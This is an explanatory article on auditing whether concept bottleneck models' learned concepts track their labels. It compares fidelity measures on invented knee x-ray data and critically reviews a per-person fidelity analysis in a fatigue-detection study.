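# Post-hoc concept fidelity: checking learned concepts against ground-truth labels

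## What it means for a learned concept to match its label

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first estimates a few named properties of its input, called concepts, and then computes its final answer from those estimates alone. For instance, a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays can first estimate whether the image shows a bone spur or a narrowed joint space. A doctor can read these estimates as reasons for the grade, but only if the "bone spur" estimate rises and falls with actual bone spurs. The two-step design doesn't guarantee this, so a post-hoc concept fidelity audit checks it after training. The auditor runs the model on labelled data and measures how closely each concept follows a reference label.

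Calculating how well a learned concept matches its label is easy. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reference label and the measure, because the same concept can score well with one choice and poorly with another.

### From x-ray to prediction

The name and the knee example come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which writes the model as f(g(x)). The concept detector g takes the input x and returns one number per concept, called the concept activation, usually between 0 and 1. The head f takes those numbers and returns the prediction.

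Suppose the detector returns 0.9 for "bone spur", 0.8 for "narrowed joint space" and 0.1 for "calcification", and the head is a weighted sum, the simplest kind. With made-up weights of 2, 3 and 1 and a constant of −2.5, the sum is 1.8, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.86 that the arthritis is severe. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is only an image artefact can replace the 0.9 with 0, and the head then gives 0.50. Being able to make such corrections is a large part of these models' appeal. But as Koh and colleagues point out, there is little reason to expect the corrections to give sensible results when the activations do not match the true concepts.

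The knee x-rays have two kinds of label. The concept labels are ten clinical findings that radiologists recorded for each knee, such as bone spurs and joint space. The task label is the overall severity grade they gave. Training fits the detector to the concept labels and the head to the task labels. The two can be trained independently, in sequence, or jointly, with a weight that sets the balance between the two objectives.

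Many models are trained without concept labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes supervised concept learning, which uses concepts annotated by people, from unsupervised concept learning, which trains only on task labels and requires people to work out afterwards what each concept stands for. The unsupervised approach is attractive because annotation is expensive, but it leaves an auditor with no obvious concept label to check against.

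The term "fidelity" is used both for audits against the concept label, which test whether "bone spur" tracks bone spurs, and for audits against the task label, which test whether it tracks severe arthritis. For example, *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration* (Jamalifard, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines concept fidelity through the correlation of concepts such as "gaze stability" with the label alert or fatigued. A high value means that the concept helps to tell alert people from tired ones, but it doesn't show whether the concept has anything to do with a stable gaze.

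Concept accuracy, the share of concept predictions that match the concept labels, can fall sharply without any change in how well a model predicts its final label. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) built a concept bottleneck model that grades pain in sheep from eight facial states, such as a flat ear or a partly closed eye. They trained it once with labels for the states and once without. Agreement with the pain label was the same both times, but concept accuracy fell from 0.801 with state labels to 0.109 without them. Picking at random among the two or three possible states for each part of the face would score about 0.40, so the model trained without state labels seems to have systematically attached names to the wrong states.

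### Four measures on ten knees

The ten knees below are invented. Two have a bone spur and five have severe arthritis.

| Knee | "Bone spur" activation | Spur present? (concept label) | Severe arthritis? (task label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.1 | no | no |
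| 9 | 0.1 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.1 | no | no |

**Concept accuracy** needs a threshold, usually 0.5. At that threshold the detector reports a spur in knees 1 and 2. It is right about knee 1, wrong about knee 2, misses the spur in knee 6 and is right about the other seven, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10. This is no better than the accuracy of a detector that outputs 0 for every knee.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of a detector's accuracy on inputs with the concept and its accuracy on inputs without it. The detector finds 1 of the 2 spurs and correctly outputs 0 for 7 of the 8 other knees, so its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 0.875)/2, or 0.69. The detector that always outputs 0 gets (0 + 1)/2, or 0.50.

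**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It compares every knee that has a spur with every knee that has none, and measures the fraction of these pairs in which the knee with the spur has the higher activation, counting a tie as half. There are 16 pairs here. Knee 1 has the higher activation in all eight of its pairs, and knee 6 only in its four pairs with knees 7 to 10. The AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

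**Point-biserial correlation** is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables is binary. It can be written as

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, s is the standard deviation of all the activations, and p is the share of inputs that have the concept. For the knees, M₁ is 0.6, M₀ is 0.3, s is 0.254 and p is 0.2, so r is 0.47. The scale runs from −1, through 0 for no linear relation, to 1.

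The same four calculations also work with the severity label in place of the spur label:

| Measure | Detector against spur label | Detector against severity label | Constant 0 against spur label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.47 | 0.79 | undefined |

The "bone spur" activation ranks every severe knee above every milder one. By AUROC or correlation, the detector has learned severity much better than spurs, and an auditor who had only the severity labels would rate it highly. Plain accuracy is the only row that clearly favors spurs, and it does so only because spurs are rare.

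AUROC and correlation also miss errors of scale. If every activation in the table were halved, no knee would reach 0.5, so balanced accuracy would drop to 0.50, but AUROC and correlation would stay the same. The head uses the raw activations, so a "bone spur" value that is always half what it should be will distort the prediction.

Even measures chosen to handle rare concepts can give misleading scores. If 100 of 10,000 knee x-rays show a spur, and a detector flags all 100 plus another 100 by mistake, half of its alarms are false. Its balanced accuracy and AUROC are still both 0.995, because the 100 mistakes are only about 1% of the 9,900 x-rays without a spur. Its correlation with the spur label is lower, at 0.70.

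Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran a similar test on 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They paired units in vision and language models with their best-matching concepts, deleted a random half of each concept's labels, and counted how often each measure fell by more than 0.001. With the concept label as the truth and the activation as the score (the paper calls these the "inverse" versions), AUROC fell for 53% of units and balanced accuracy for 64%. Plain accuracy fell for 24% and correlation for 99%. Correlation did equally well when the researchers added false labels instead of deleting true ones.

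This seems to contradict *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), which rejects accuracy for unbalanced concepts and uses AUROC on the grounds that it is robust to imbalance. AUROC is robust in the sense that a detector that never fires cannot score above 0.5, however rare the concept. But when negatives vastly outnumber positives, even a large number of false alarms may barely lower the score. For a rare concept, correlation is probably the safer single number, and it should be reported with recall, the share of true cases that the detector finds.

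The sheep model shows why relying on a single pooled number is risky. Its concept accuracy is 0.801, lower than the 0.869 of a rule that always predicts the most common state for each part of the face. Yet it detects 52.5% of rotated ears, which make up 9.1% of the ears, and 58.7% of partly closed eyes, which make up 14.2% of the eyes. Its average recall over the seven states with enough examples is 0.563, against 0.429 for the constant rule, which gets three states entirely right and four entirely wrong. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the model gives up a little accuracy on common states to detect the rare ones that indicate pain.

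The paper's counts suggest a different explanation for the shortfall. The model makes roughly 386 errors on 1,941 labelled regions, and about 224 of them are on one common nose shape that it mostly fails to recognise. On ears and eyes alone, its accuracy is about 0.91, against 0.86 for the constant rule. So even by plain accuracy, the model does fine on two of the three parts of the face, and the problem is the nose. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model, but it can't be seen from either 0.801 or 0.563.

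None of the four measures shows what in the image the detector responds to. If every x-ray with a spur in the audit data came from the same machine, a detector of that machine's image noise would also score well. Koh and colleagues give the same warning about concept accuracy, because a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still score well on a skewed validation set. A detector can also score high despite leakage, where its activation carries information about the task label beyond what the concept's name implies.

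### One concept, one person, one input

An audit can cover a whole dataset, as above, and report one figure per concept. It can also compute the same figure using only the inputs from a single person, hospital or device. Or it can check a single input, for example by testing whether the "bone spur" activation is right for a particular x-ray.

A concept can match its label well across a dataset without doing so within each person's data. Suppose that every x-ray of one patient has a spur and scores 0.8, while every x-ray of another has none and scores 0.2. The correlation over the pooled images is 1, but neither patient's images vary in label or score, so there is no correlation to compute within either patient. A detector that had only learned to tell the two patients apart would produce the same scores. A concept can also work for most people but fail for a few who have too few inputs to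 lower the average much. The main reason to audit each person separately is to find those few.

The drawback is smaller samples, which make correlations noisier. The fatigue study has 560 ten-second recordings from 18 people, or about 31 each. In the knee example, there are 45 ways to place two spurs among ten knees, and 5 of them produce a correlation of 0.47 or more with the activations in the table. A detector whose activations were unrelated to spurs would therefore do at least that well one time in nine.

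Unless the activations tie, two inputs, one with the concept and one without, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1 and an AUROC of 1 or 0. With one input, both measures are undefined. Correlation compares the average activation of inputs with the concept to that of inputs without it, and one of those groups is empty. AUROC compares pairs made of one input from each group, and there are no pairs. A better estimator can't fix this, because both measures describe how activations vary across inputs and a single input has no variation.

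For a single input, the auditor can still measure the error, the difference between the label and the activation. For knee 6, the label is 1 and the activation is 0.3, so the detector is off by 0.7. With many concepts, the auditor can also count how many are right for that input. Both measures require someone to label that input, which is feasible in a pilot study but rarely in daily use. One alternative is to score an input by its distance from stored examples of the concept.

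*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani et al., 2026) audits concepts in retinal images by repeatedly masking different patches of a single image and recording how each concept's response shifts. It then fits a surrogate model that predicts the shift from the pattern of masked patches, and calls the quality of that fit "fidelity". For one of the two systems tested, the fit reaches an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.85. But this figure measures how predictably a concept responds to masking, so a detector that consistently confused blood vessels with lesions could score just as high. The paper checks agreement with clinical labels separately, as "attribution accuracy".

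### Other meanings of "fidelity" and "post-hoc"

*ConceptSMILE* uses "fidelity" in the more common sense. In most of the literature on explaining AI, fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model it explains. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) describes it as "the degree to which an explanation captures model behavior". Measuring fidelity in this sense doesn't involve reference labels. If a model calls every husky a wolf because of the snow in the background, an explanation that cites the snow has high fidelity.

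Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call this faithfulness and test it by checking whether a simple surrogate can reproduce the model's outputs from the explanation. They say the notion does not extend to concept bottleneck models, where the explanation is already part of the model. That is reasonable for their sense of the word, at least with a strict bottleneck, but faithfulness in this sense does not show that the concepts match their labels. For example, the pain score of the sheep model without concept labels depends only on the eight activations, yet the names on those activations are wrong.

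*A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) uses "concept fidelity" in a third sense, to mean that inputs of the same class share their concepts. The score for two inputs of one class is the number of concepts that both have divided by the number that at least one has. If the model finds {black wing, long beak} in one crow and {black wing, long beak, white belly} in another, the score is 2/3. This rewards consistency, so a model that assigned the same wrong concepts to every crow would score 1. It can also penalise a correct detector. Knees 1 and 2 in the table both have severe arthritis but only one has a spur, so a detector that reported this accurately would lose points. From here on, concept fidelity means how closely activations follow a reference label, and that label has to be specified each time.

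"Post-hoc" can describe either when a model is measured or how it was built. A post-hoc fidelity audit takes place after training and changes nothing in the model, while a post-hoc concept bottleneck model is built from a network that is already trained. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) starts with an ordinary trained network that has no concepts. For each concept, the method uses example images with and without it, 50 pairs in the paper's experiments, to find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates the two sets. A new image's position along that direction is its concept activation, and a new head learns to predict from these activations. Where no example images exist, the direction can come from a text description of the concept.

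A post-hoc concept bottleneck model can undergo a post-hoc audit like any other model, and needs one just as much. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that even random directions, which have no meaning, can preserve enough information from the original network for the head to reach high task accuracy.

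## A fatigue detector audited person by person

In March 2026, Jamalifard and colleagues at the University of Essex proposed concept fidelity as a way to find the people for whom a model's concepts don't work. They had built a detector of mental fatigue and tested it on 18 volunteers. Its average accuracy was 72%, but it was 97% for one volunteer and 54% for another, when guessing would give about 50%. Common methods of estimating a model's uncertainty work on one prediction at a time, and the group wanted a single figure for each person.

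The work is part of EyeWarn, a University of Essex project to build mobile technology that monitors the eyes for signs of mental strain in real time.

### The recordings

Each volunteer, a healthy adult, sat in a laboratory for 40 to 60 minutes with their chin on a rest. They began with eye-movement tasks, such as looking towards a target, looking away from it, or following it as it moved. They then did about 30 minutes of visual search and mental arithmetic, to tire them, before repeating the eye-movement tasks. The researchers labelled the recordings from the first round of eye-movement tasks "alert" and those from the second "fatigued".

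An eye tracker recorded the eyes 2,000 times a second, while near-infrared sensors recorded activity in the front of the brain. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues, 2026) describes how such sensors work. A lamp on the scalp shines two wavelengths of light into the head, and a detector a few centimetres away measures how much comes back out. Blood absorbs the two wavelengths differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the readings follow the oxygen supply to the outer centimetre or two of the cortex. That supply rises when the area is active.

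The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. Half of the 560 windows are labelled alert and half fatigued. Each person contributed about 31 windows, but because of the overlap, these cover only about 80 seconds of alert recording and 80 seconds of fatigued recording, assuming the windows ran on without gaps.

The researchers held out each person in turn, trained a new model on the other 17, and tested it on the person held out. This is a much harder test than mixing everyone's windows together. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example using simulated brain-wave data, with 20 recordings from each of 30 people. Accuracy was 97.0% when the same people appeared in the training and test data, and 71.0% when each person was held out.

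### From 90 features to a fatigue score

The detector starts from 90 numbers per window. Of these, 42 describe the eyes, including pupil size, gaze speed and blink rate, and 48 describe the near-infrared signals.

It then rescales every feature relative to the person's own alert state:

x̃ = (x − μ)/(σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature over that person's alert windows, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If someone blinks 10 times a minute when alert, with a standard deviation of 5, then a window with 20 blinks a minute gets a value of 2.

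For each of the four concepts, a small network then learns how much weight to give each feature and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Training uses fatigue labels but no concept labels, so the researchers interpreted the concepts afterwards by correlating their activations with the input features.

| Concept | What it mainly reflects | Correlation with fatigue label, full dataset |
|---|---|---|
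| Oculomotor dynamics | Acceleration, turning speed and spread of gaze | 0.86 |
| Gaze stability | Slope and angular changes of gaze | −0.65 |
| Prefrontal hemodynamics | Near-infrared signals | −0.68 |
| Multimodal | Eye and brain signals in combination | 0.70 |

The evidence for the names is thin. The oculomotor dynamics concept correlates most strongly with gaze acceleration, but the correlation is 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the concept. Jamalifard and colleagues take the prefrontal concept's negative correlation as consistent with a less active prefrontal cortex in tired people. But Hamann and colleagues found studies in which oxygenated blood rose with fatigue, others in which it fell, and one with no consistent trend, so a positive correlation would also have found support in the literature.

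The detector then applies a soft threshold to each activation C:

C̃ = σ(2(C − τ))

In this formula σ is the logistic function and τ is a learned threshold that starts at 0.5. An ordinary threshold would return 0 or 1, but with τ at 0.5 this one returns 0.27 for an activation of 0 and 0.73 for an activation of 1, so even a very strong concept counts as only moderately "high".

Three rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, combine the results:

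- **R1:** if oculomotor dynamics is high, fatigue is likely. The rule's strength is β₁C̃₁.
- **R2:** if gaze stability or prefrontal hemodynamics is high, fatigue is likely. Its strength is β₂(C̃₂ + C̃₃ − C̃₂C̃₃), a smooth version of "or".
- **R3:** if a weighted average of all four concepts is high, fatigue is likely. Its strength is β₃ times that average.

A final layer takes a weighted sum of the three strengths and turns it into a fatigue score between 0 and 1. The weights β are learned in training.

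The rules look readable, but R2 seems inconsistent with the table. Gaze stability and prefrontal hemodynamics both fall with fatigue, so high values should make fatigue less likely. Suppose the two concepts are 0.7 and 0.8 in an alert window and 0.3 and 0.2 in a fatigued one. With thresholds of 0.5 and β₂ set to 1, R2 has a strength of 0.86 in the alert window and 0.61 in the fatigued one. The final layer can correct for this by giving R2 a negative weight, so the prediction may still be correct, but anyone who read the rule literally would be misled.

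The signs are reversed in the per-person results. R2 was stronger in fatigued windows, by 0.05 on average, and R1 was slightly weaker, although its concept supposedly rises with fatigue. Jamalifard and colleagues attribute the sign of R1 to its learned weight. The concepts may also have changed direction from one training run to the next. Each of the 18 held-out tests uses a newly trained model, and without concept labels nothing in training determines whether "gaze stability" should go up or down when people tire.

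### The score and its blind spots

Concept fidelity for person s is the average strength of the link between the four concepts and the fatigue label, using only that person's windows:

Φ(s) = ¼(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃| + |r₄|)

Each r is the point-biserial correlation between one concept's activations and the label. Someone with correlations of 0.6, −0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 would score 0.40. Rule fidelity is calculated the same way, using the strengths of the three rules instead of the concepts' activations.

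Because the concepts are scored against the task label, a high score doesn't show that their names are accurate. A perfect score would even be a bad sign for interpretability, since all four concepts would have to match the same label exactly, making them copies of one concept. The training objective discourages this by penalizing correlations between concepts.

Fidelity uses absolute values because some concepts rise with fatigue and others fall, but this also hides reversals. If all four concepts moved in the opposite direction for one person, fidelity could still be high, but the head would have learned the usual direction from the other 17 people and would tend to classify that person as fatigued when alert. This could well happen in practice, since Jamalifard and colleagues report that some participants had weak or reversed rule responses.

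Even a concept unrelated to the label would, on average, score above zero. Over 31 independent windows, its absolute correlation with the label would average about 0.15 by chance, and the overlap between windows probably raises this figure.

Mean fidelity across the 18 people was 0.41, well below the average absolute correlation of 0.72 in the concept table. Pooling people is unlikely to explain the gap, because if everyone contributes as many alert as fatigued windows, differences between people add noise to the pooled correlation and tend to lower it. More likely, the full-dataset correlations include scores for people the models had trained on, so 0.41 is closer to what a new user should expect.

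### Ten people and a cut-off

The detector's mean accuracy was 72.1% (95% confidence interval: 66.4% to 77.8%). The best of the tuned conventional models, a support vector machine, reached 69.4% on the same features, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). Across the 18 people, concept fidelity correlated with accuracy (0.843), though the sample is small for such an estimate.

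The paper gives the results for ten of the 18, listed here from highest to lowest concept fidelity. The last three columns show each rule's average strength in fatigued windows minus its average in alert windows.

| Person | Concept fidelity | Rule fidelity | Accuracy (%) | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P007 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 96.7 | −0.03 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| P006 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 86.4 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.00 |
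| P016 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 81.4 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.00 |
| P010 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 85.0 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.00 |
| P011 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 83.5 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.00 |
| P018 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 85.0 | −0.04 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| P002 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 58.0 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| P009 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 54.4 | +0.00 | +0.02 | +0.00 |
| P001 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 58.3 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.00 |
| P005 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 55.3 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.00 |

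Jamalifard and colleagues suggest using fidelity in validation and pilot studies, where some labels are available, to flag people who need recalibration or a sensor check. They don't propose a cut-off, but the ten rows are enough to test one roughly.

A fidelity cut-off of 0.30 flags P009, P005 and P001, three of the four people for whom the detector's accuracy is below 60%, and none of the six for whom it works well. This cut-off misses P002, whose fidelity of 0.39 is close to the group average although the detector is right only 58% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 0.40 also catches P002, still without a false alarm.

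This apparently perfect result comes from choosing the cut-off after seeing the answers, and the ten rows make the task easy because they include nobody with accuracy between 58.3% and 81.4%. From the published averages, the eight missing people must have a mean accuracy of about 69% and a mean fidelity of about 0.41, so a cut-off of 0.40 could easily flag several of them. The cut-off also relies on a small gap, between P002 at 0.39 and P018 at 0.44. With about 31 windows, a single correlation of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.15, and averaging four of them would not bring that below 0.07, which is still larger than the gap.

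Rule fidelity does better on these rows. A threshold of 0.30 flags all four poorly served people and nobody else, and the next lowest score is 0.44. This is not very surprising, because the rules are one step closer to the final prediction, and the closer a measure is to the output, the more it simply measures accuracy.

Fidelity may not be needed to detect a failure like P005's, because anyone who has the labels to compute it can also compute accuracy, which is 55.3% for P005 and leaves little doubt that something is wrong. Fidelity could help diagnose the problem by showing which of the four concepts had stopped following the label. But the score averages the four correlations, and the paper doesn't report them separately for each person. The separate correlations would be more useful than the average to someone trying to repair the detector.

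It is also unclear what recalibration would involve, because the detector had already rescaled every feature to each person's own alert baseline, including for the four people it served worst. The study doesn't test whether any further adjustment helps them, and leaves adaptation for low-fidelity people to future work.

Once the detector is in daily use, there are normally no labels, so fidelity can't be computed. Jamalifard and colleagues note this and list a label-free substitute as future work. Two of them, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, have since explored disagreement between separately trained concept detectors as a possible substitute in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

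The University of Essex (2026) held a focus group on fatigue detection at work as part of EyeWarn. Participants worried that a system that couldn't adapt to individual baselines would misclassify people, and they wanted workers to be able to challenge a classification. A low fidelity score from a pilot study would give a worker like P005 good grounds to do so.

### Which parts of the model matter

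Jamalifard and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Main version | 72.1 |
| No rules | 72.0 |
| Without oculomotor dynamics | 73.4 |
| Without gaze stability | 72.4 |
| Without prefrontal hemodynamics | 70.9 |
| Without multimodal | 71.2 |
| Thresholds fixed at 0.5 | 70.6 |
| Different "or" in R2 (Łukasiewicz) | 72.9 |
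| Global normalisation | 80.3 |
| No calibration | 66.9 |

The rules make almost no difference to accuracy, which the researchers accept in exchange for a model that people can inspect. Of the four concepts, oculomotor dynamics has the highest correlation with fatigue, at 0.86, yet removing it raises accuracy by 1.3 points. That gain is only about seven windows out of 560, too few to show that the concept does harm. Still, the result shows that a concept can follow the task label closely and give the head nothing that it can't get from the other three.

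Normalisation affects accuracy far more than anything else in the table. Global normalisation, which uses the training group's mean and standard deviation instead of each person's own baseline, raises accuracy to 80.3%. Jamalifard and colleagues still treat the personal version as their main result, because statistics from one group may not carry over to new users or new settings. Their experiment suggests otherwise for new users, since every test person was new to the model and global normalisation was eight points more accurate. It might still do worse with another eye tracker or in a lorry cab, but the study can't show whether it would because its data come from only one laboratory.

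The researchers credit personal calibration with a gain of 5.2 points over the "no calibration" version, which scored 66.9%. The paper describes that version only as "train-only" and doesn't explain how it differs from global normalisation, which also takes its statistics from the training group.

The personal baseline has another problem. To compute it, the researchers had to know which of the test person's windows were alert, and they then scored the detector on those same windows. *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from wrist sensors, distinguishes a baseline recorded before use from statistics that use data recorded after the prediction. It points out that readers can't tell from the normalisation formula which one a study used. A fatigue monitor at work could record a baseline at the start of a shift, but it would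 then score only windows recorded after that baseline.

Scoring the same alert windows that set a person's baseline can make the two classes look different even when nothing about the person has changed. Those windows have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on every feature by construction, while other windows scatter more widely because the baseline wasn't fitted to them. If the features were random noise and the baseline came from 16 independent alert windows, the average squared value of a normalised feature would be about 1.3 times as large in the "fatigued" windows as in the alert ones. A model could learn this difference, which would raise both accuracy and fidelity. There is no evidence that the Essex detector did, and the 80.3% result shows that a detector can do well without it.

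### Fatigued, or just later in the session

A window is labeled fatigued only because it was recorded after the search and arithmetic tasks, even if the person was still wide awake. Jamalifard and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with the small sample. Anything else that changes over the session, such as practice at the eye-movement tasks or a sensor that slips a little, will also separate the two classes.

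Evidence from driving suggests this is a serious weakness. Giorgi, Ronca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the time-on-task*, had 14 professional drivers do a monotonous 45-minute drive, once in a simulator and once on real roads without traffic. They found no significant differences in the drivers' eye and heart activity between the beginning and end of the drive. But they found clear differences between the moments of lowest and highest drowsiness, as measured by brain waves. This second comparison is a little unfair, because picking each driver's extremes enlarges any difference that goes along with drowsiness. Still, the results suggest that the end of a long task is a poor guide to when a particular person is tired.

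Time and fatigue can push the same signal in opposite directions. *Mental fatigue prediction during eye-typing* reports an experiment in which people typed by looking at letters. They blinked less often as the session went on, but more often at higher levels of fatigue. A detector trained on time-based labels would therefore learn that tired people blink less. The peak speed of eye movements rose over the session, whereas Hamann and colleagues list slower eye movements as a sign of fatigue. This matters for the Essex detector because its oculomotor concept relies mostly on how gaze accelerates and turns.

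A low fidelity score doesn't always mean the model is at fault. P005's 0.14 may be due to a bad sensor or unusual eye movements, but a good fatigue detector would score about as low on someone who wasn't tired after half an hour of arithmetic.

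## What the correlation between fidelity and accuracy shows

Jamalifard and colleagues present the correlation of 0.843 between fidelity and accuracy as evidence that concept fidelity measures reliability, but they computed both scores from the same windows and the same alert or fatigued labels. A concept that separates a person's fatigued windows from the alert ones will correlate with the label and also help the head classify the windows. A strong correlation was therefore likely, and it doesn't show that fidelity provides any information beyond accuracy.

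### Why the two scores rise together

A simplified case, which the paper doesn't work through, shows how tight the link is. Take one person and one concept, with equal numbers of alert and fatigued windows. Suppose the activations follow a normal distribution in each state, with the same standard deviation σ, and the two averages are D apart. The variance of all the activations together is then σ² + D²/4, and the correlation with the label is

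r = (D/2)/√(σ² + D²/4)

The most accurate way to classify a window is to put a threshold halfway between the two averages. Each average is then D/2 from the threshold, so the share of windows on the correct side is N(D/2σ), where N is the cumulative normal distribution function. Solving the first equation for D/2σ gives r/√(1 − r²), and therefore

best accuracy = N(r/√(1 − r²))

In this case the correlation alone determines the best possible accuracy, which is 56% for a correlation of 0.14, 67% for 0.41 and 87% for 0.75. In the fatigue study, the person with a fidelity of 0.14 had an accuracy of 55.3%, the group averaged 72.1% with a mean fidelity of 0.41, and the person with a fidelity of 0.75 had an accuracy of 96.7%.

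The match is only illustrative. Real activations lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be exactly normal. Fidelity averages four correlations, while the head applies thresholds learned from other people's data. The head also combines four concepts, which can be more accurate than using any one alone. If all four had the same correlation with the label and varied independently within each state, the quantity inside N would double.

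| Person | Concept fidelity | Predicted accuracy, one concept (%) | Predicted accuracy, four independent concepts (%) | Observed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P007 | 0.75 | 87 | 99 | 96.7 |
| P006 | 0.55 | 74 | 91 | 86.4 |
| P018 | 0.44 | 69 | 84 | 85.0 |
| P002 | 0.39 | 66 | 80 | 58.0 |
| P009 | 0.25 | 60 | 70 | 54.4 |
| P005 | 0.14 | 56 | 61 | 55.3 |

For all six people the detector served well, accuracy is between the two predictions or within two points of the higher one. P002 and P009 are 8 and 6 points below the lower one, but with about 31 windows the standard error of an accuracy is about 9 points. Both curves are almost straight over this range, so accuracies that followed either curve exactly would have a correlation with fidelity close to 1, and the observed value of 0.843 needs no special explanation.

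Research on brain-computer interfaces offers a close parallel. Kojima and Lotte (2026), in *Quantifying Event-Related (De)Synchronization Variability for Brain-Computer Interface*, recorded scalp signals from 133 people who imagined moving their left or right hand. They correlated several measures of each person's signal variability with how accurately a classifier could tell which hand the person was imagining. Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and −0.4, but one measure reached −0.6 to −0.8. Kojima and Lotte think this is probably because of how that measure is defined. It divides the variance within each class by the total variance, which includes the gap between the classes, so it already partly reflects the separation that the classifier relies on.

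Concept fidelity also depends on the variance within classes, since for a concept and a two-valued label, 1 − r² equals the within-class variance divided by the total variance. The link between class separability and accuracy can be even closer than in the fatigue study. In *Data-Centric Neuromotor Interfaces for Portable Human-Machine Interaction*, a 2026 study of hand gestures, an index of class separability explained 98.5% of the variation in classifier accuracy across sensor set-ups, after the researchers rescaled the index to account for the number of sensors.

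### Eighteen people with about 31 windows each

Jamalifard and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for the correlation of 0.843. That rules out a correlation of zero, which was implausible anyway. The paper doesn't give a confidence interval, but the standard method can supply one. It converts r to arctanh(r), which for n independent pairs has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), as *Assessing time series correlation significance* explains. Here arctanh(0.843) is 1.23 and 1/√15 is 0.26, so the 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 1.74 on the converted scale, or from 0.62 to 0.94 as a correlation. Fidelity could therefore account for anything from 38% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between people.

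The ten published rows also fall into two clusters, one below 60% accuracy and one above 80%. Fidelity and accuracy correlate at 0.89 across all ten. The correlation is 0.27 among the four people in the lower cluster and 0.38 among five of the six in the upper cluster, excluding P007. Groups of four and five are far too small to establish either value, but in the published rows, fidelity separates the two clusters without reliably ranking people within them.

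Each person has only a small number of windows, and these are not independent because each shares half its data with the next. The noise floor of 0.15, which is the average score of a concept unrelated to fatigue, assumes independent windows. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) explain in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that such dependence leaves fewer effective observations than the raw count.

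*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* gives a formula for the effective number of independent samples, based on how strongly each series correlates with itself at different delays. If the overlap is the only source of dependence, neighbouring windows correlate at about 0.5 and the 31 windows are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, which raises the noise floor from 0.15 to 0.20.

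Physiological signals also drift, which can raise the floor much further. If neighbouring windows correlated at 0.8, and the correlation shrank by the same factor with each further step, the 31 windows would carry only about as much information as six independent ones. An unrelated concept would then have an average absolute correlation of about 0.38, close to the study's mean fidelity of 0.41. The paper doesn't report how strongly neighbouring windows correlate, so the true floor is unknown. P005 and P001, at 0.14 and 0.16, are at the floor even on the most favourable assumption.

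The detector may still have learned something. The head learns the direction of each concept from the other 17 people, so drift unrelated to fatigue is as likely to lower a person's accuracy as to raise it. With drift alone, average accuracy would stay at 50%, well below the observed 72.1%. Only fidelity turns drift into an apparently good score, because it uses absolute values.

Individual accuracies are uncertain too. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, warns that theoretical chance is only the average score expected from guessing, so it can't serve as the threshold for a small sample. In *A pediatric near-infrared spectroscopy brain-computer interface*, which used the same kind of brain sensor as the fatigue study, a participant had to exceed 60% over 60 trials to beat guessing at the 95% level. With 31 independent windows, the equivalent is 21 correct answers, or 68%. The four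 people with accuracies below 60% are all well below that, so both of their scores are consistent with guessing.

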